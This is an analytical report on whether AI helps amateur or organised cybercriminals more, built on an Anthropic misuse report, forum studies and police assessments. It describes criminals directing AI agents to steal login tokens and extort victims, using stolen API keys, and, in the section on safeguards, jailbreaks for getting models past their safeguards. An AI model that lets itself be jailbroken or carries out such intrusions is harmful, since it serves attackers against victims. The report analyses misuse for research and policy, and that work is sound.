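KillSec is closer to an organised group than to an amateur network, despite the ages of its suspects. It lasted more than two years, divided up the work and had customers. Investigators have not said whether it had a reliable way to launder money. TeamPCP is somewhere in between. It had money and a brand, but some of its members also belonged to other crews.

Students can be well organised too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group in China's Hunan province that included at least two undergraduates. Its members shared tools and records, divided their projects into separate streams and left AI agents searching for software flaws while they were away. One stream found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. This was espionage rather than extortion, but the group ran its agents much as a research team would.

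If police and journalists count KillSec as another case of teenagers using AI, they will credit amateurs with gains that went to an organised group. They could also make the reverse mistake and take a lone Russian-speaking extortionist with good tools for a gang.

### ShinyHunters affiliates and other professional thieves

The most detailed evidence on profit-driven groups comes from the same report by Anthropic, which can see how offenders use its Claude models. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026. The criminal hackers it describes used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

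Several of the cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, Scattered Spider's ally. Each used their own tools and methods, but Anthropic considers them part of one operation, with the same path from stolen passwords to extortion. Their ways of making money included selling data and access, stealing directly and demanding ransoms. One claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security weaknesses to two companies that the same person was extorting.

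A French-speaking affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and had software search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. The results went to a Telegram group, sorted into more than 100 types. The affiliate also ran a shop for stolen payment cards, but carelessly exposed the address of a server used in the thefts, so belonging to an established crew doesn't guarantee good security.

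Another affiliate broke into a company that provides online software to businesses and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents then did nearly all the copying of login tokens, which let a computer stay signed in without a password.

Several reports give times for attacks like these.

| Offender | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliate | Copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations | About 34 hours |
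| ShinyHunters affiliate, in another attack | Went from one stolen developer login to full control of a victim's cloud systems | About 3 hours |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | Attacked about 30 AI companies | About 4 days |
| Unnamed offender seeking money | Compromised thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours |

The first three rows come from Anthropic and the last from The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

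These attacks were fast, but we can't measure uplift from their times without knowing how long the same people took before. Anthropic defines uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth, yet it gives no earlier rate for the ShinyHunters affiliates. It says that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an informed judgement from people who study attacks professionally, but they work for the company whose product is in question and don't show how they reached it. The Seoul ringleader's record before and after he adopted AI agents is still better evidence of a change in speed, although it covers only one man.

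Revenue figures are even scarcer. The Russian-speaking extortionist in the table had earlier stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through either a ransom or a sale. Even the lower figure is more than 200 times the average demand in the Seoul case. But Anthropic doesn't report that anyone paid, so the case is weak evidence of revenue.

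### Ransomware gangs

In gangs that rent out their ransomware, a core group maintains the software and servers, and affiliates break into victims' networks. LockBit, once among the largest, extorted more than $120 million between 2019 and early 2024, when police took over its systems. According to Krebs on Security (2024), its affiliates could keep 60 to 80 per cent of each ransom.

That division gives a rough idea of how AI might affect each side. Suppose a victim pays $1 million. At LockBit's rates, the affiliate gets $600,000 to $800,000 and the core group gets the rest. If AI agents could do the affiliate's job, the core group could keep the whole sum, which is 2.5 to 5 times its previous share. If instead a model could write the software and run the servers, an affiliate could leave the gang and keep the whole sum, but that is only 1.25 to 1.67 times its previous share. This calculation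 ignores the cost of AI, which was only about $50 per successful break-in in the attacks on online shops.

On these assumptions the core group has more to gain, because affiliates currently receive most of the money and AI agents are becoming good at the affiliates' work. But the core group also uses affiliates to spread the risk of arrest, so it may prefer to keep sharing the proceeds, especially if affiliates using AI bring in many more victims.

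KillSec is evidence for the opposite. If investigators are right that AI helped build and maintain its infrastructure, models can do some of the core group's work too, and starting a new ransomware service takes fewer skilled people. That may partly explain KillSec's low prices, though it could also have been undercutting rivals to win customers.

Russian-speaking criminals were also using AI to choose victims by 2025. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, summarises a case Anthropic published that August, in which someone on a Russian-speaking forum used Claude to profile victims. A gang could use such profiles to judge whom to attack and how much to demand, which could increase its income without more break-ins.

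### Scam compounds

Online fraud depends more on labour than ransomware does. In the scam compounds of South-East Asia, criminal companies use large numbers of workers, many held by force, to message strangers. As with sextortion rings, a model could take over many of the conversations and let the companies target people in countries whose languages the workers don't speak.

Criminals already use AI for other kinds of fraud. According to ASIS International's summary, they use it at every stage, including to analyse stolen data and create false identities. Anthropic's 2026 cases include a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. A large fraud company could probably expand such schemes quickly, because it already has people to move the money.

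Automation might reduce the need for those people. The Russian-speaking extortionist had a system of bots that opened accounts at online exchanges and marketplaces and passed their identity checks. Anthropic says only that the extortionist kept the accounts for later operations, but verified accounts in other people's names are useful for moving stolen money. If such software becomes cheap and reliable, amateurs could overcome their greatest weakness, though so far the example comes from an experienced criminal.

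### The argument that amateurs gain more

This argument depends on amateurs starting with less expertise. LockBit already had skilled people, so it was able to collect its $120 million before AI agents could do much of the work. A cheap model helps someone without such colleagues more.

Anthropic's view that lone criminals have caught up with state-sponsored hackers supports this argument. The company found that in many of the criminal cases, the person giving instructions may not have understood the victim's systems and left the details to the model.

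Its main example of an individual is a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media in spring 2026. The activist used stolen access keys to get AI for free during a month-long campaign, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The case is stronger evidence that one skilled person can now do the work of several than it is for Anthropic's interpretation, that AI is turning low-level activists into advanced attackers. The activist had built a custom tool to find the keys, and also directed the development of a new attack method, which a beginner would have struggled to do.

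AI may also replace partners whom amateurs once had to recruit, which would save them from sharing the money and from trusting people who might talk to the police. The novice in Addis Ababa seems to have broken into companies alone, though there are no confirmed earnings. KillSec used AI but still had a developer and a negotiator. The developer may have joined before the models were good enough to do that work, but the negotiator's role suggests that getting paid still took human effort.

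### The argument that organised groups gain more

The opposing argument is based on the later stages of the crime. If AI makes breaking in easy for everyone, a group that already knows how to get paid can profit from each extra break-in, whereas an amateur may end up with stolen files that nobody will buy.

There is fairly good evidence that established groups are better at getting paid. The ShinyHunters affiliates could sell what they stole in several ways, while the Seoul ring got money from almost none of the companies it threatened. The evidence that AI has widened this gap is weaker. Established groups already earned more per break-in before AI, and nobody has published the incomes of a comparable gang and amateur crew before and after they adopted it.

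Organised groups also have the resources to test their tools. The best example again comes from espionage, where a Russian group that Anthropic links to a known state-backed operation had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rewrite it if they did. A criminal gang with a few programmers could probably copy this. A lone beginner could ask an agent to do the same, but would be less likely to notice if it failed.

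Money also helps criminals get access to AI, though less than one might expect. Brokers sell stolen access keys, but some ShinyHunters affiliates used keys they found on their victims' systems. Buyers without reliable contacts are easier to cheat. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered customers cheap access to Claude, then stole their logins and secretly sent their requests to a different model. Some of those customers may have been ordinary people looking for a discount.

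CrowdStrike compared four criminal groups of differing skill that were active between May and August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED. All four used versions of Claude or of the open-weight DeepSeek models and kept their agents working for long periods without supervision. Two groups, one Chinese-speaking and one working in Spanish and English, had sophisticated software to direct the models. The second compromised at least 15 organisations in its campaign against Argentine healthcare.

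The other two groups, one Russian-speaking and one Indonesian-speaking, showed less technical skill but still compromised multiple targets. This supports the view that AI makes up for a lack of skill. It doesn't show that these two groups gained more from AI than the more skilled pair, because that would require knowing what each group could do without it. All four groups had left their servers open to anyone, so the comparison excludes more careful groups.

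### Amateurs as suppliers

Amateurs who can break in but can't get paid may sell the access to someone who can. TeamPCP's contest invited such sales. Besides a $1,000 prize for the winner, the group offered to pay separately for useful access, which it could then use for extortion. If AI enables many more beginners to break into companies, more access will be for sale and its price will probably fall. Most of the money might then go to the buyers, even though the beginners had gained a new ability.

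KillSec's rental service connected the two kinds of offender in the other direction. Customers could use tools they hadn't built, and the group gained more people to carry out attacks. AI would have helped both sides if it made the service cheaper to run and targets easier to find. Police records of payments between KillSec and its affiliates could show how they divided that gain, if investigators can trace the cryptocurrency.

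## What criminal forums show about AI use

The cases described so far leave out nearly everyone who tried AI and gave up. Criminal forums help fill that gap, because members ask for advice there and complain when a tool doesn't work. Three research teams that studied these forums found that AI had changed hacking much less than the headlines suggest. In the largest study, people who could already program got most of the benefit.

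### The Cambridge study

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre holds more than 100 million posts from hacking and fraud forums. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched them for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They published the study in March 2026 and later extended it to July.

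Hughes and colleagues describe two scenarios for how far AI might change cybercrime. In the more extreme one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", a single person can buy a "crime gang in a box", a set of AI agents that does most of the work of a criminal business. This would matter far more to amateurs than to organised groups, because it would replace the colleagues amateurs lack. In the milder scenario, "vibercrime", offenders use AI for programming and routine chores, but cybercrime remains much the same kind of business. The name comes from vibe coding, telling a model what a program should do and accepting its code without studying it. The researchers found modest signs of both scenarios but no transformation.

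Two researchers read 3,203 of the threads. They drew 600 at random, half of them spread across topics, and a language model picked the other 2,603 as likely to discuss vibe coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions. This reading matters more than the headline figure of 97,895 threads, because the search words included "model" and "prompt", which people also use when they aren't talking about AI. The language model classified 97 per cent of the threads as "other".

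### Ready-made scripts and rented attacks

Novices on these forums seldom needed AI to write attack software, because someone else had already written it. Hughes and colleagues describe how people who sold hacking tools found that customers needed help running them, and eventually made more money by running the tools themselves and selling the result, a practice that became crime-as-a-service.

One example is the "booter", a website that knocks other websites offline for a fee. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, describes booters as cheap, easy to access and difficult to stop. Police seized about 60 booter domains in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. The novice in Cisco Talos's logs who argued with a model over faults in a program for knocking websites offline could have hired a booter instead. AI therefore adds very little to what someone who only wants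 to knock a website offline can already do.

Forum members also share scripts, which developers often give away once they no longer work well. This leaves novices with ineffective tools, which a model could in theory update. But in the threads up to December 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new vulnerability or make malicious software harder to detect. More experienced members often mocked those who posted their attempts.

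People who could already program said AI saved them time, mostly on ordinary tasks such as fixing errors, and often in their day jobs. Several said users need to understand code to find which part has broken. Cisco Talos reached much the same conclusion from offenders' prompts. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the posts are only rough evidence of how much time they saved.

AI made more difference to low-paid schemes that were already largely automated, such as romance fraud and filling websites with text to earn advertising money. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a summary of the study for the public, also mentions social media bots used for harassment and fraud. But the website owners complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and some romance fraudsters thought they were losing victims to chatbots.

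### "Dark AI" products

Some sellers offer chatbots made for crime, known as "dark AI", of which WormGPT and FraudGPT are the best known. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to these chatbots and much speculation about them, but hardly anyone who described using one successfully. The apparent developers of one widely reported chatbot admitted in 2024 that it was only an unrestricted version of ChatGPT, and that anyone could get similar results without it.

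Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, read 163 conversations from January to July 2025 on 21 forums, some of which vet their members. They counted 27 dark AI products, 21 of which came up only once or twice. Some seemed unfinished or disappeared within months. Experienced members dismissed several as scams or as ordinary models with a new name. Novices were the most likely to fall for these and could end up paying for a product that taught them nothing.

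New AI tools keep appearing for sale on criminal forums. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found a subscription service called Luciferus that can generate malicious software. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen access to AI models. The models available in late 2026 are far more capable than those behind the early products, so the forums' poor opinion of dark AI may be out of date, although adverts don't show whether the new products work as described.

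### Complaints about safeguards

The forums provide some of the best evidence that safeguards hinder ordinary offenders. Members often discuss "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found that early attempts often succeeded, but from late 2024 members complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to slower, less capable open-weight models that they ran on their own computers. Jailbreaks still circulated in 2026 but had become more elaborate.

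Some members also worried about being watched. Dupont and colleagues found a consensus that OpenAI and Anthropic were helping the police, and experienced members warned others not to put identifying details in their prompts. The man in Addis Ababa did not take this precaution and gave Claude his résumé.

Hughes and colleagues see further evidence in paid services that fabricated intimate images, since people would be unlikely to pay for images they could easily make themselves. They suggest tracking these prices to measure how well safeguards work. This is a good idea, but one 2023 advert offered images for only $1 each. At that price, safeguards may have brought the seller business without deterring many buyers.

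Safeguards probably reduce AI's help to novices more than its help to skilled offenders. A programmer can ask for ordinary software, which the model has no obvious reason to refuse, and then use it in a crime. A novice is more likely to ask for the whole attack. Forum complaints may exaggerate the effect of safeguards, though, because they come from people the safeguards stopped. Someone with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet, since the developer may block it once it becomes known.

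### Learning from other people

Hughes and colleagues think the fear that chatbots will teach bored teenagers to hack is overstated, because newcomers value the company and shared identity as much as the knowledge. On hacking forums, members earn respect by showing skill and look down on "skids", or script kiddies. Many resent AI-written posts, and one complained that the whole point of a forum was to talk to humans. New America's account of how teenagers enter cybercrime also supports Hughes and colleagues' view.

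Forum members have chosen to learn from other people. People who are happy to learn from a chatbot have less reason to join, so researchers who study forums will tend to miss them. The forums also seem to be losing young members. Users complained of falling traffic and an ageing membership, whereas members of the Com are young.

### Coding assistants in 2026

Hughes and colleagues extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 closely. They found that forum members had begun using Claude for programming in large numbers from January, as ordinary software companies had. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others had working programs but struggled to maintain them because they didn't understand the code.

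Many forum members announced projects they had finished with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from them. Prices for software work were falling too. Hughes and colleagues call the gain "a new baseline rather than a gold rush". When every offender can program faster, none gains an advantage over the others, but victims may still face more attacks.

AI agents mostly did dull work, such as maintaining systems and running bots. Few forum members seem to have been doing anything like the break-ins that the man in Addis Ababa carried out in the same half-year, or at least few were willing to talk about it.

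The abstract of the peer-reviewed version of *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* said that offenders were not widely using AI as a "skill multiplier" for criminal programming. The extended version drops that phrase from its abstract and says that AI wasn't widely helping people overcome skill barriers. It also describes coding assistants as multiplying existing skills. The University of Edinburgh's headline that AI "fails to make inroads" therefore seems too strong for 2026.

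A language model picked 548 of the 575 threads. Hughes and colleagues had found earlier that its selections leaned heavily towards long discussions of vibe coding and were misleading when read alone. So the extension is better evidence of what AI users were saying than of how common they were. But mentions of Claude across the whole collection rose rapidly in early 2026, which supports the finding that use of Claude was spreading.

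Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI may affect cybercrime most by putting programmers out of work and pushing some of them into crime. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that people who write malicious software for a living also fear losing work to AI. Laid-off programmers would strengthen amateur networks by adding skilled members rather than novices. So far the evidence consists of posts by worried people, and the researchers don't identify anyone who turned to crime after losing a job to AI.

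### Stages of fraud on Dread

Forum posts also provide evidence about which stages of a crime AI helps with. In *All the Pieces Matter!* (November 2026), Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues studied Dread, a large English-language forum on the dark web. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments written between February 2018 and January 2026 on nine boards about fraud and hacking. They grouped the boards into six stages of a crime and searched them for 32 AI-related terms.

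| Stage | Posts and comments | AI mentions | AI mentions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking skills and tools | 65,332 | 682 | 104 |
| Getting stolen data | 102,059 | 96 | 9 |
| Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 17 |
| Forged identities | 16,645 | 30 | 18 |
| Carrying out bank fraud | 6,467 | 3 | 5 |
| Laundering and cash-out | 11,231 | 5 | 4 |

Members mentioned AI only eight times on the boards for bank fraud and laundering. These boards are small, and would have had only about 25 mentions if their members had mentioned AI as often as people on the boards for stolen data, fraud methods and forged identities. The shortfall is real, but much smaller than the raw counts of 682 and 8 suggest.

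Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that discussion of AI is concentrated in the preparatory stages, though more precisely it is concentrated on the hacking board. Although they count forged identities among the later, operational stages, people discussing them mentioned AI slightly more often than people discussing fraud methods did.

The search also missed some discussion of AI. The published list of terms leaves out the plain word "AI" and DeepSeek, the second most discussed legal AI tool in Dupont and colleagues' sample. Money launderers may well write "AI" where hackers would name a model, so differences in vocabulary could explain part of the gap between the boards.

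The timing suggests slow adoption at the later stages. The first AI mention on the bank fraud board came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first on the laundering board after 27 months. Posts about laundering attracted the most replies, with a median of four compared with two for bank fraud. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that each laundering case may need its own advice, depending on where the money came from and where it has to go. They expect that if AI ever becomes important in the practical side of fraud, it will show up in laundering first.

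Most accounts (72 per cent) posted about only one stage, and people who discussed laundering were less likely than expected to also discuss bank fraud or forged identities. Someone who learns to hack with AI on Dread may therefore know little about cashing out. Sundriyal and colleagues say that their data can't show whether the silence about AI at the later stages reflects a real limit, a delay or the way fraudsters talk in semi-public places.

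### What forum posts leave out

People can talk about AI without using it, while a fraudster who has a chatbot correct the grammar in every message may never think to mention it. Successful offenders have a stronger reason to stay silent, because a method can lose its value once others copy it. Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that members may withhold their best knowledge, and that some of the posts they read may come from security analysts posing as criminals.

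The Com mainly meets on Discord and Telegram, where there is far more to read than on forums. Flare, the company that supplied Dupont and colleagues' data, was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from forums and marketplaces in November 2025. It also gathered more than 240 million messages from Telegram channels. Even if those messages cover the whole month, they outnumber the forum and marketplace posts by more than 50 to 1. Hughes and colleagues accept that much of the activity may have moved to such services, but argue that forums are still big markets and that major advances elsewhere would have reached them.

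Organised groups are also missing from the forum studies. Hughes and colleagues deliberately excluded serious organised crime, and a gang with its own programmers has little need to ask for help in public. The studies therefore compare skilled offenders with unskilled ones, not organised groups with amateur networks.

Dupont and colleagues also excluded discussions of AI-made intimate images, partly because these came mainly from low-level hacking forums. That choice suited a study of innovation in cybercrime, but it left out the kind of abuse in which AI may most help people who lack skills or accomplices.

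None of the studies provides a reliable count of novices who overcame a barrier with AI. The language model used in the Cambridge study put 106 threads in that category, but the researchers checked and found that it had misclassified almost every thread. They ignored these counts, so their conclusions about novices depend on their own reading.

The data also end too early to settle the question for late 2026. The conversations Dupont and colleagues studied end in July 2025, the Dread posts in January 2026 and the Cambridge threads in July 2026, so none of them cover that autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks.

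Evidence from actual incidents also suggests that AI played a limited role up to mid-2026, though this evidence has different weaknesses. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews a year of the company's cases to the end of June 2026. It confirmed only 34 cases involving AI, and in nearly all of them the attackers had simply made fake versions of AI sites or software to infect people looking for the real ones. But investigators can rarely tell whether a model helped write the code used in an attack, so Sophos may have missed many other cases.

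### The missing market for AI tools

Hughes and colleagues argue that when a criminal tool works, people start selling it, adapting it and writing guides to it. If AI had brought large gains, they would have expected to see a market for AI services that run criminal operations by now, even if the most successful offenders said nothing. They found no such market, and no serious malicious software with a language model built in.

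This argument is reasonable for tools that are hard to obtain but weaker for AI, because anyone can subscribe to a coding agent or download one of the free hacking programs used in Seoul and by the website operator. Hughes and colleagues themselves noticed that when forum members asked for AI-driven bots, others usually told them to use legitimate companies' products. ReliaQuest, a security company, says that much of the underground market deals in access to existing models because building a good hacking tool is expensive and difficult.

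Other observers do see a market. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon described a surge in AI crime tools. Sophos' *AI in the underground* gives examples from spring 2026, including a service that supposedly uses machine learning to sort stolen company data for sale. If it works, it would help with the second stage of a crime, where amateurs have often failed. Sophos also saw more offers in 2026 to hire or work with people who know how to use AI. However, it didn't test the tools, and it says that sellers use the AI label for marketing.

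The history of dark AI shows that criminals will sell AI products whether or not they work. Counting adverts is therefore a poor way to measure uplift, and a lack of adverts doesn't prove there is no uplift. The falling price of software work on the forums may be more informative. If AI caused the fall, buyers now pay less for programming and sellers earn less. That would help offenders who can't program, even if they never learn to use AI themselves.

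## What police and security agencies say

Police hear from victims, question suspects and search their devices, so they can learn about offenders who never discuss AI on a forum. Europol and Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) both say that AI is lowering the barrier to entry for crime. Neither says that amateurs gain more from it than organised groups do, and the few figures from the FBI suggest organised fraud more than amateur crime.

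### Europol

Europol's latest annual review of internet crime, *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), mainly covers 2025 and is dated 28 April 2026 in Riehle's *IOCTA 2026* (2026). Europol writes that as AI tools become more accessible, criminals "are able to lower the barrier to entry", work on a larger scale and take less direct part in their crimes. It states this without hedging, but gives no figures and no example of someone who turned to crime because AI made it possible.

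Most of the detail concerns established groups. Fraud networks outside the EU use generative AI to tailor their stories to European victims and to write code and call-centre scripts. Their voice chatbots screen possible victims "at industrial volume" and pass the promising ones to human operators. This screening helps a lot if a group has many operators, but is less useful to someone working alone, who has no staff to take the calls. Some ransomware services have also added AI features to attract customers.

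Europol is inconsistent about AI agents. Its chapter on fraud calls them "a developing driver for crime", but its outlook says, without describing a case, that criminals "have already begun" using agents that can carry out entire crimes almost unaided. Anthropic caught an extortionist using Claude Code in 2025, which gives the stronger claim some support, though a person was still directing that agent.

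Only one police case in the assessment centres on AI. It involved a subscription service for AI-made abuse images of children. A 28-year-old man created and managed the service, and about 1,500 people belonged to a community where members exchanged technical advice. By the end of 2025, investigators had identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests. The case is solid evidence that AI can support a criminal business, but it is hard to classify as amateur or organised because the man had paying customers in many countries, as an organised enterprise might, yet Europol doesn't mention any staff.

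### Project Compass and the Com

Europol calls the Com an extremely serious threat to children and says its networks consist largely of children aged 8 to 17. That is younger than the FBI's typical range of 11 to 25, and Europol doesn't explain where its figure comes from. Europol separately discusses the alliance of Scattered Spider, ShinyHunters and Lapsus$, some of whose members appear to use the same encrypted channels as the Com.

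Neither passage mentions AI, although Europol put AI in the assessment's subtitle and discusses it in connection with fraud, ransomware and abuse images. If investigators had found that AI was central to how these young networks operate, Europol would probably have said so. The omission is still weak evidence that AI was not central, since police may not have known which tools the suspects used.

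Europol also coordinates Project Compass, an operation against the Com that started in January 2025 and involves 28 countries. Europol said in early 2026 that police had made 30 arrests and identified 179 suspects through the project in its first year. Those numbers are small for a network with thousands of members, and they can't show how the suspects committed their crimes.

Britain set up a joint intelligence unit in October 2025, with Europol among its partners, to deal with forums whose members coerce girls into harming themselves. The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) reports that the unit had received 540 referrals by March 2026. The unit supported 337 investigations in Britain and abroad, and police made 14 arrests in Britain. The NCA's account of this work doesn't mention AI. Not everyone in these networks is a teenager;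 the assessment also describes the conviction of Bradley Talbot, a 29-year-old who moderated a Com group of around 6,000 members.

### The National Crime Agency's two assessments

The National Crime Agency's (NCA) view of AI changed considerably in a year. In its *National Strategic Assessment 2025 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2025), which uses information up to the end of 2024, the NCA wrote that serious and organised criminals had not yet widely adopted generative AI, which for the time being served to "amplify existing risks, rather than creating new ones". It expected "more organised crime groups and lone offenders" to use AI as it became cheaper, but did not suggest that either would benefit more.

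Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, was more dramatic at about the same time. Insurance Journal (2025) quoted her in March as saying that "AI-driven attacks are becoming more precise and devastating". Both agencies could be right if a few attackers were using AI very effectively and most were not using it at all. But readers who saw only her quotation would have got a very different impression of how common it was for attackers to use AI.

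In 2026, the National Crime Agency (NCA) wrote that AI tools "are lowering barriers to entry" by giving people with little technical expertise what they need to offend. But it also found that cybercriminals' overall capabilities "did not increase in 2025". It called the improvements in AI-written malicious software "incremental" and saw no substantial change in the overall threat from fraud. Harm from cybercrime rose, which the NCA attributed to a small number of very damaging attacks, such as the one on Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion.

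These findings are compatible if AI has brought in newcomers who are still much less capable than established criminals. They also suggest that any effect was modest in 2025, because a large number of capable new offenders should have raised the NCA's estimate of the threat.

The NCA uses fixed terms for probability, so its confidence in different claims is easy to compare.

| Claim | Assessment | Term used | Probability |
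|---|---|---|---|
| Technology is reshaping organised crime | 2026 | "almost certainly" | 95–100% |
| Crime-as-a-service will increasingly let low-skilled offenders use advanced technologies such as AI | 2026 | "highly likely" | 80–90% |
| Access to technology such as chatbots has worsened financial sextortion | 2025 | "likely" | 55–75% |
| AI tools are lowering barriers to entry | 2026 | None | None given |

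The NCA's most confident statement is about digital technology in general, including social media, so it is weak evidence about AI. The agency gives no probability for the claim about barriers. It may regard that claim as an established fact, but it doesn't describe anyone who could not have offended without AI.

The forecast about low-skilled offenders is the closest to a prediction that amateurs will benefit. In that forecast, though, they get AI through crime-as-a-service, so the sellers would profit too. The sextortion claim is about organised fraud more than amateurs, because the NCA links the trend to methods from West Africa. The NCA also blames online guides, which offenders could follow without a chatbot.

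In its 2026 assessment, the NCA also says that young hackers from English-speaking countries benefit from their native English when they deceive staff. Separately, it expects AI translation to help offenders who don't speak English target British victims more convincingly. The NCA doesn't connect these findings, but if both are right, AI will erode one of the Com's main advantages over Russian-speaking gangs.

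The NCA has also found that offenders used AI-generated false documents to get round identity checks, which helps them commit fraud and launder money. This could make cashing out easier for amateurs, who have often failed at that stage. But the NCA doesn't say who used the documents, and professional launderers have at least as much use for them.

In 2025 the National Crime Agency was almost certain that the cybercrime threat from Britain and other English-speaking countries had grown since 2023, because of young hackers in the Com. It considered this threat highly unlikely to match that from countries where the state tolerates cybercrime. One reason was that Britain has relatively few technically capable cybercriminals, though AI might change that. The other was that police in English-speaking countries can arrest offenders, and better AI models would not prevent this.

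The National Crime Agency's director general, Graeme Biggar, was more alarmed about the Com's other crimes. About Manchester reports that he called networks of mostly teenage boys dedicated to causing harm a "deeply concerning" trend. His concern was cruelty to victims, whether or not the boys can hack.

### The FBI's count of AI complaints

The FBI provides the only large set of figures. Its 2025 report counts 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of all reported losses. According to PPC Land, this is the first edition to isolate losses from schemes that refer to AI, which the FBI does by labelling complaints about fraud, extortion and other crimes rather than treating AI as a separate type of crime.

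Investment scams account for $632 million, or about 71 per cent, of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The largest part of investment fraud involves cryptocurrency. Victims reported losing $7.2 billion to it in 2025, and the FBI attributes it largely to the criminal enterprises behind South-East Asia's scam compounds. Organised groups therefore probably received much of the money in the AI-related cases, though the FBI hasn't published a breakdown by offender.

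It is harder to tell from the figures how much AI helped those groups. Scam compounds made huge sums before they had good models, and about 93 per cent of investment losses in 2025 were not labelled as AI-related. The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. But investment scams tend to involve large sums with or without AI, so the difference doesn't show that AI makes a scam more profitable.

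The FBI says its count may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". Victims can miss AI because a message written by a model looks much like any other. The NCA wrote in 2025 that by 2029 people would almost certainly be unable to detect deepfakes. If so, victims may miss more of it, and the number of complaints could stay level while criminals' use of AI rose.

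The count can also be too high, so even "floor" is too strong. For example, fraudsters might promise profits from an "AI trading program" that doesn't exist, and a victim who repeats the pitch would then be reporting an AI-related scam even though the offender never used AI. Without a sample of complaints that investigators have checked, nobody can tell whether overcounting or undercounting is the larger error.

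Loss figures also understate the harm from the kinds of crime that young networks commit. People under 20 made 11,316 sextortion reports to the FBI in 2025, but their recorded losses averaged about $115. The FBI recorded $32 million in ransomware losses from around 3,600 complaints. It warns that this total normally leaves out lost business and repairs, which made up most of the damage at Marks & Spencer and Transport for London. Dollar losses would therefore be a poor way to compare amateurs with organised fraudsters even if the FBI knew which group was behind each complaint.

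### The rise in autumn 2026

These assessments mostly describe 2025, when AI agents were much less capable. Reports from autumn 2026 suggest that the situation has changed quickly.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the agency's explanation that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

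Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) compares this with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen about eightfold. This is the strongest figure in any of the autumn announcements, but it includes all breaches through unauthorised access, whether or not AI was used. Many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI, but that is an inference. One attack on a company that stores data for others can also lead to many reports, so the number of attacks may have grown less than the number of reports.

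The FBI then warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

None of this establishes who the attackers are. The NCSC describes their methods, the Japanese figure concerns their victims, and the FBI warns about their choice of targets. Resold access to models doesn't distinguish amateurs from professionals, since both the man in Addis Ababa and some ShinyHunters affiliates used stolen access. South Korean police had evidence of which models were used in the attacks on banks, but it did not show whether one person or an organised group was behind them.

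The NCSC's finding that attacks have become cheaper and more persistent suggests that lone offenders gain more per person than gangs do, provided they can direct an agent. A gang could already pay people to keep trying, while someone working alone had to do it personally or give up. But an organised group can run many agents at once and has better ways to make money from what the agents find.

### Where the assessments can go wrong

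Which offenders an agency sees depends on its sources and remit. Europol draws mainly on intelligence from major investigations it supported in 2025. These tend to involve large cross-border networks, so Europol is more likely to notice AI use by an organised fraud ring than by a teenager who attacks one website. The NCA's assessments cover serious and organised crime, so they also give less attention to minor offences by people acting alone.

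Arrests can bias the picture in the other direction. British police can arrest a 17-year-old in England much more easily than a ransomware developer in Russia, and they can then search the teenager's phone for chats with an AI model. If Russian gangs use the same models, police may never see the evidence. Police priorities can add to this bias, since Project Compass and the British intelligence unit will probably identify more young offenders whether or not their number is growing.

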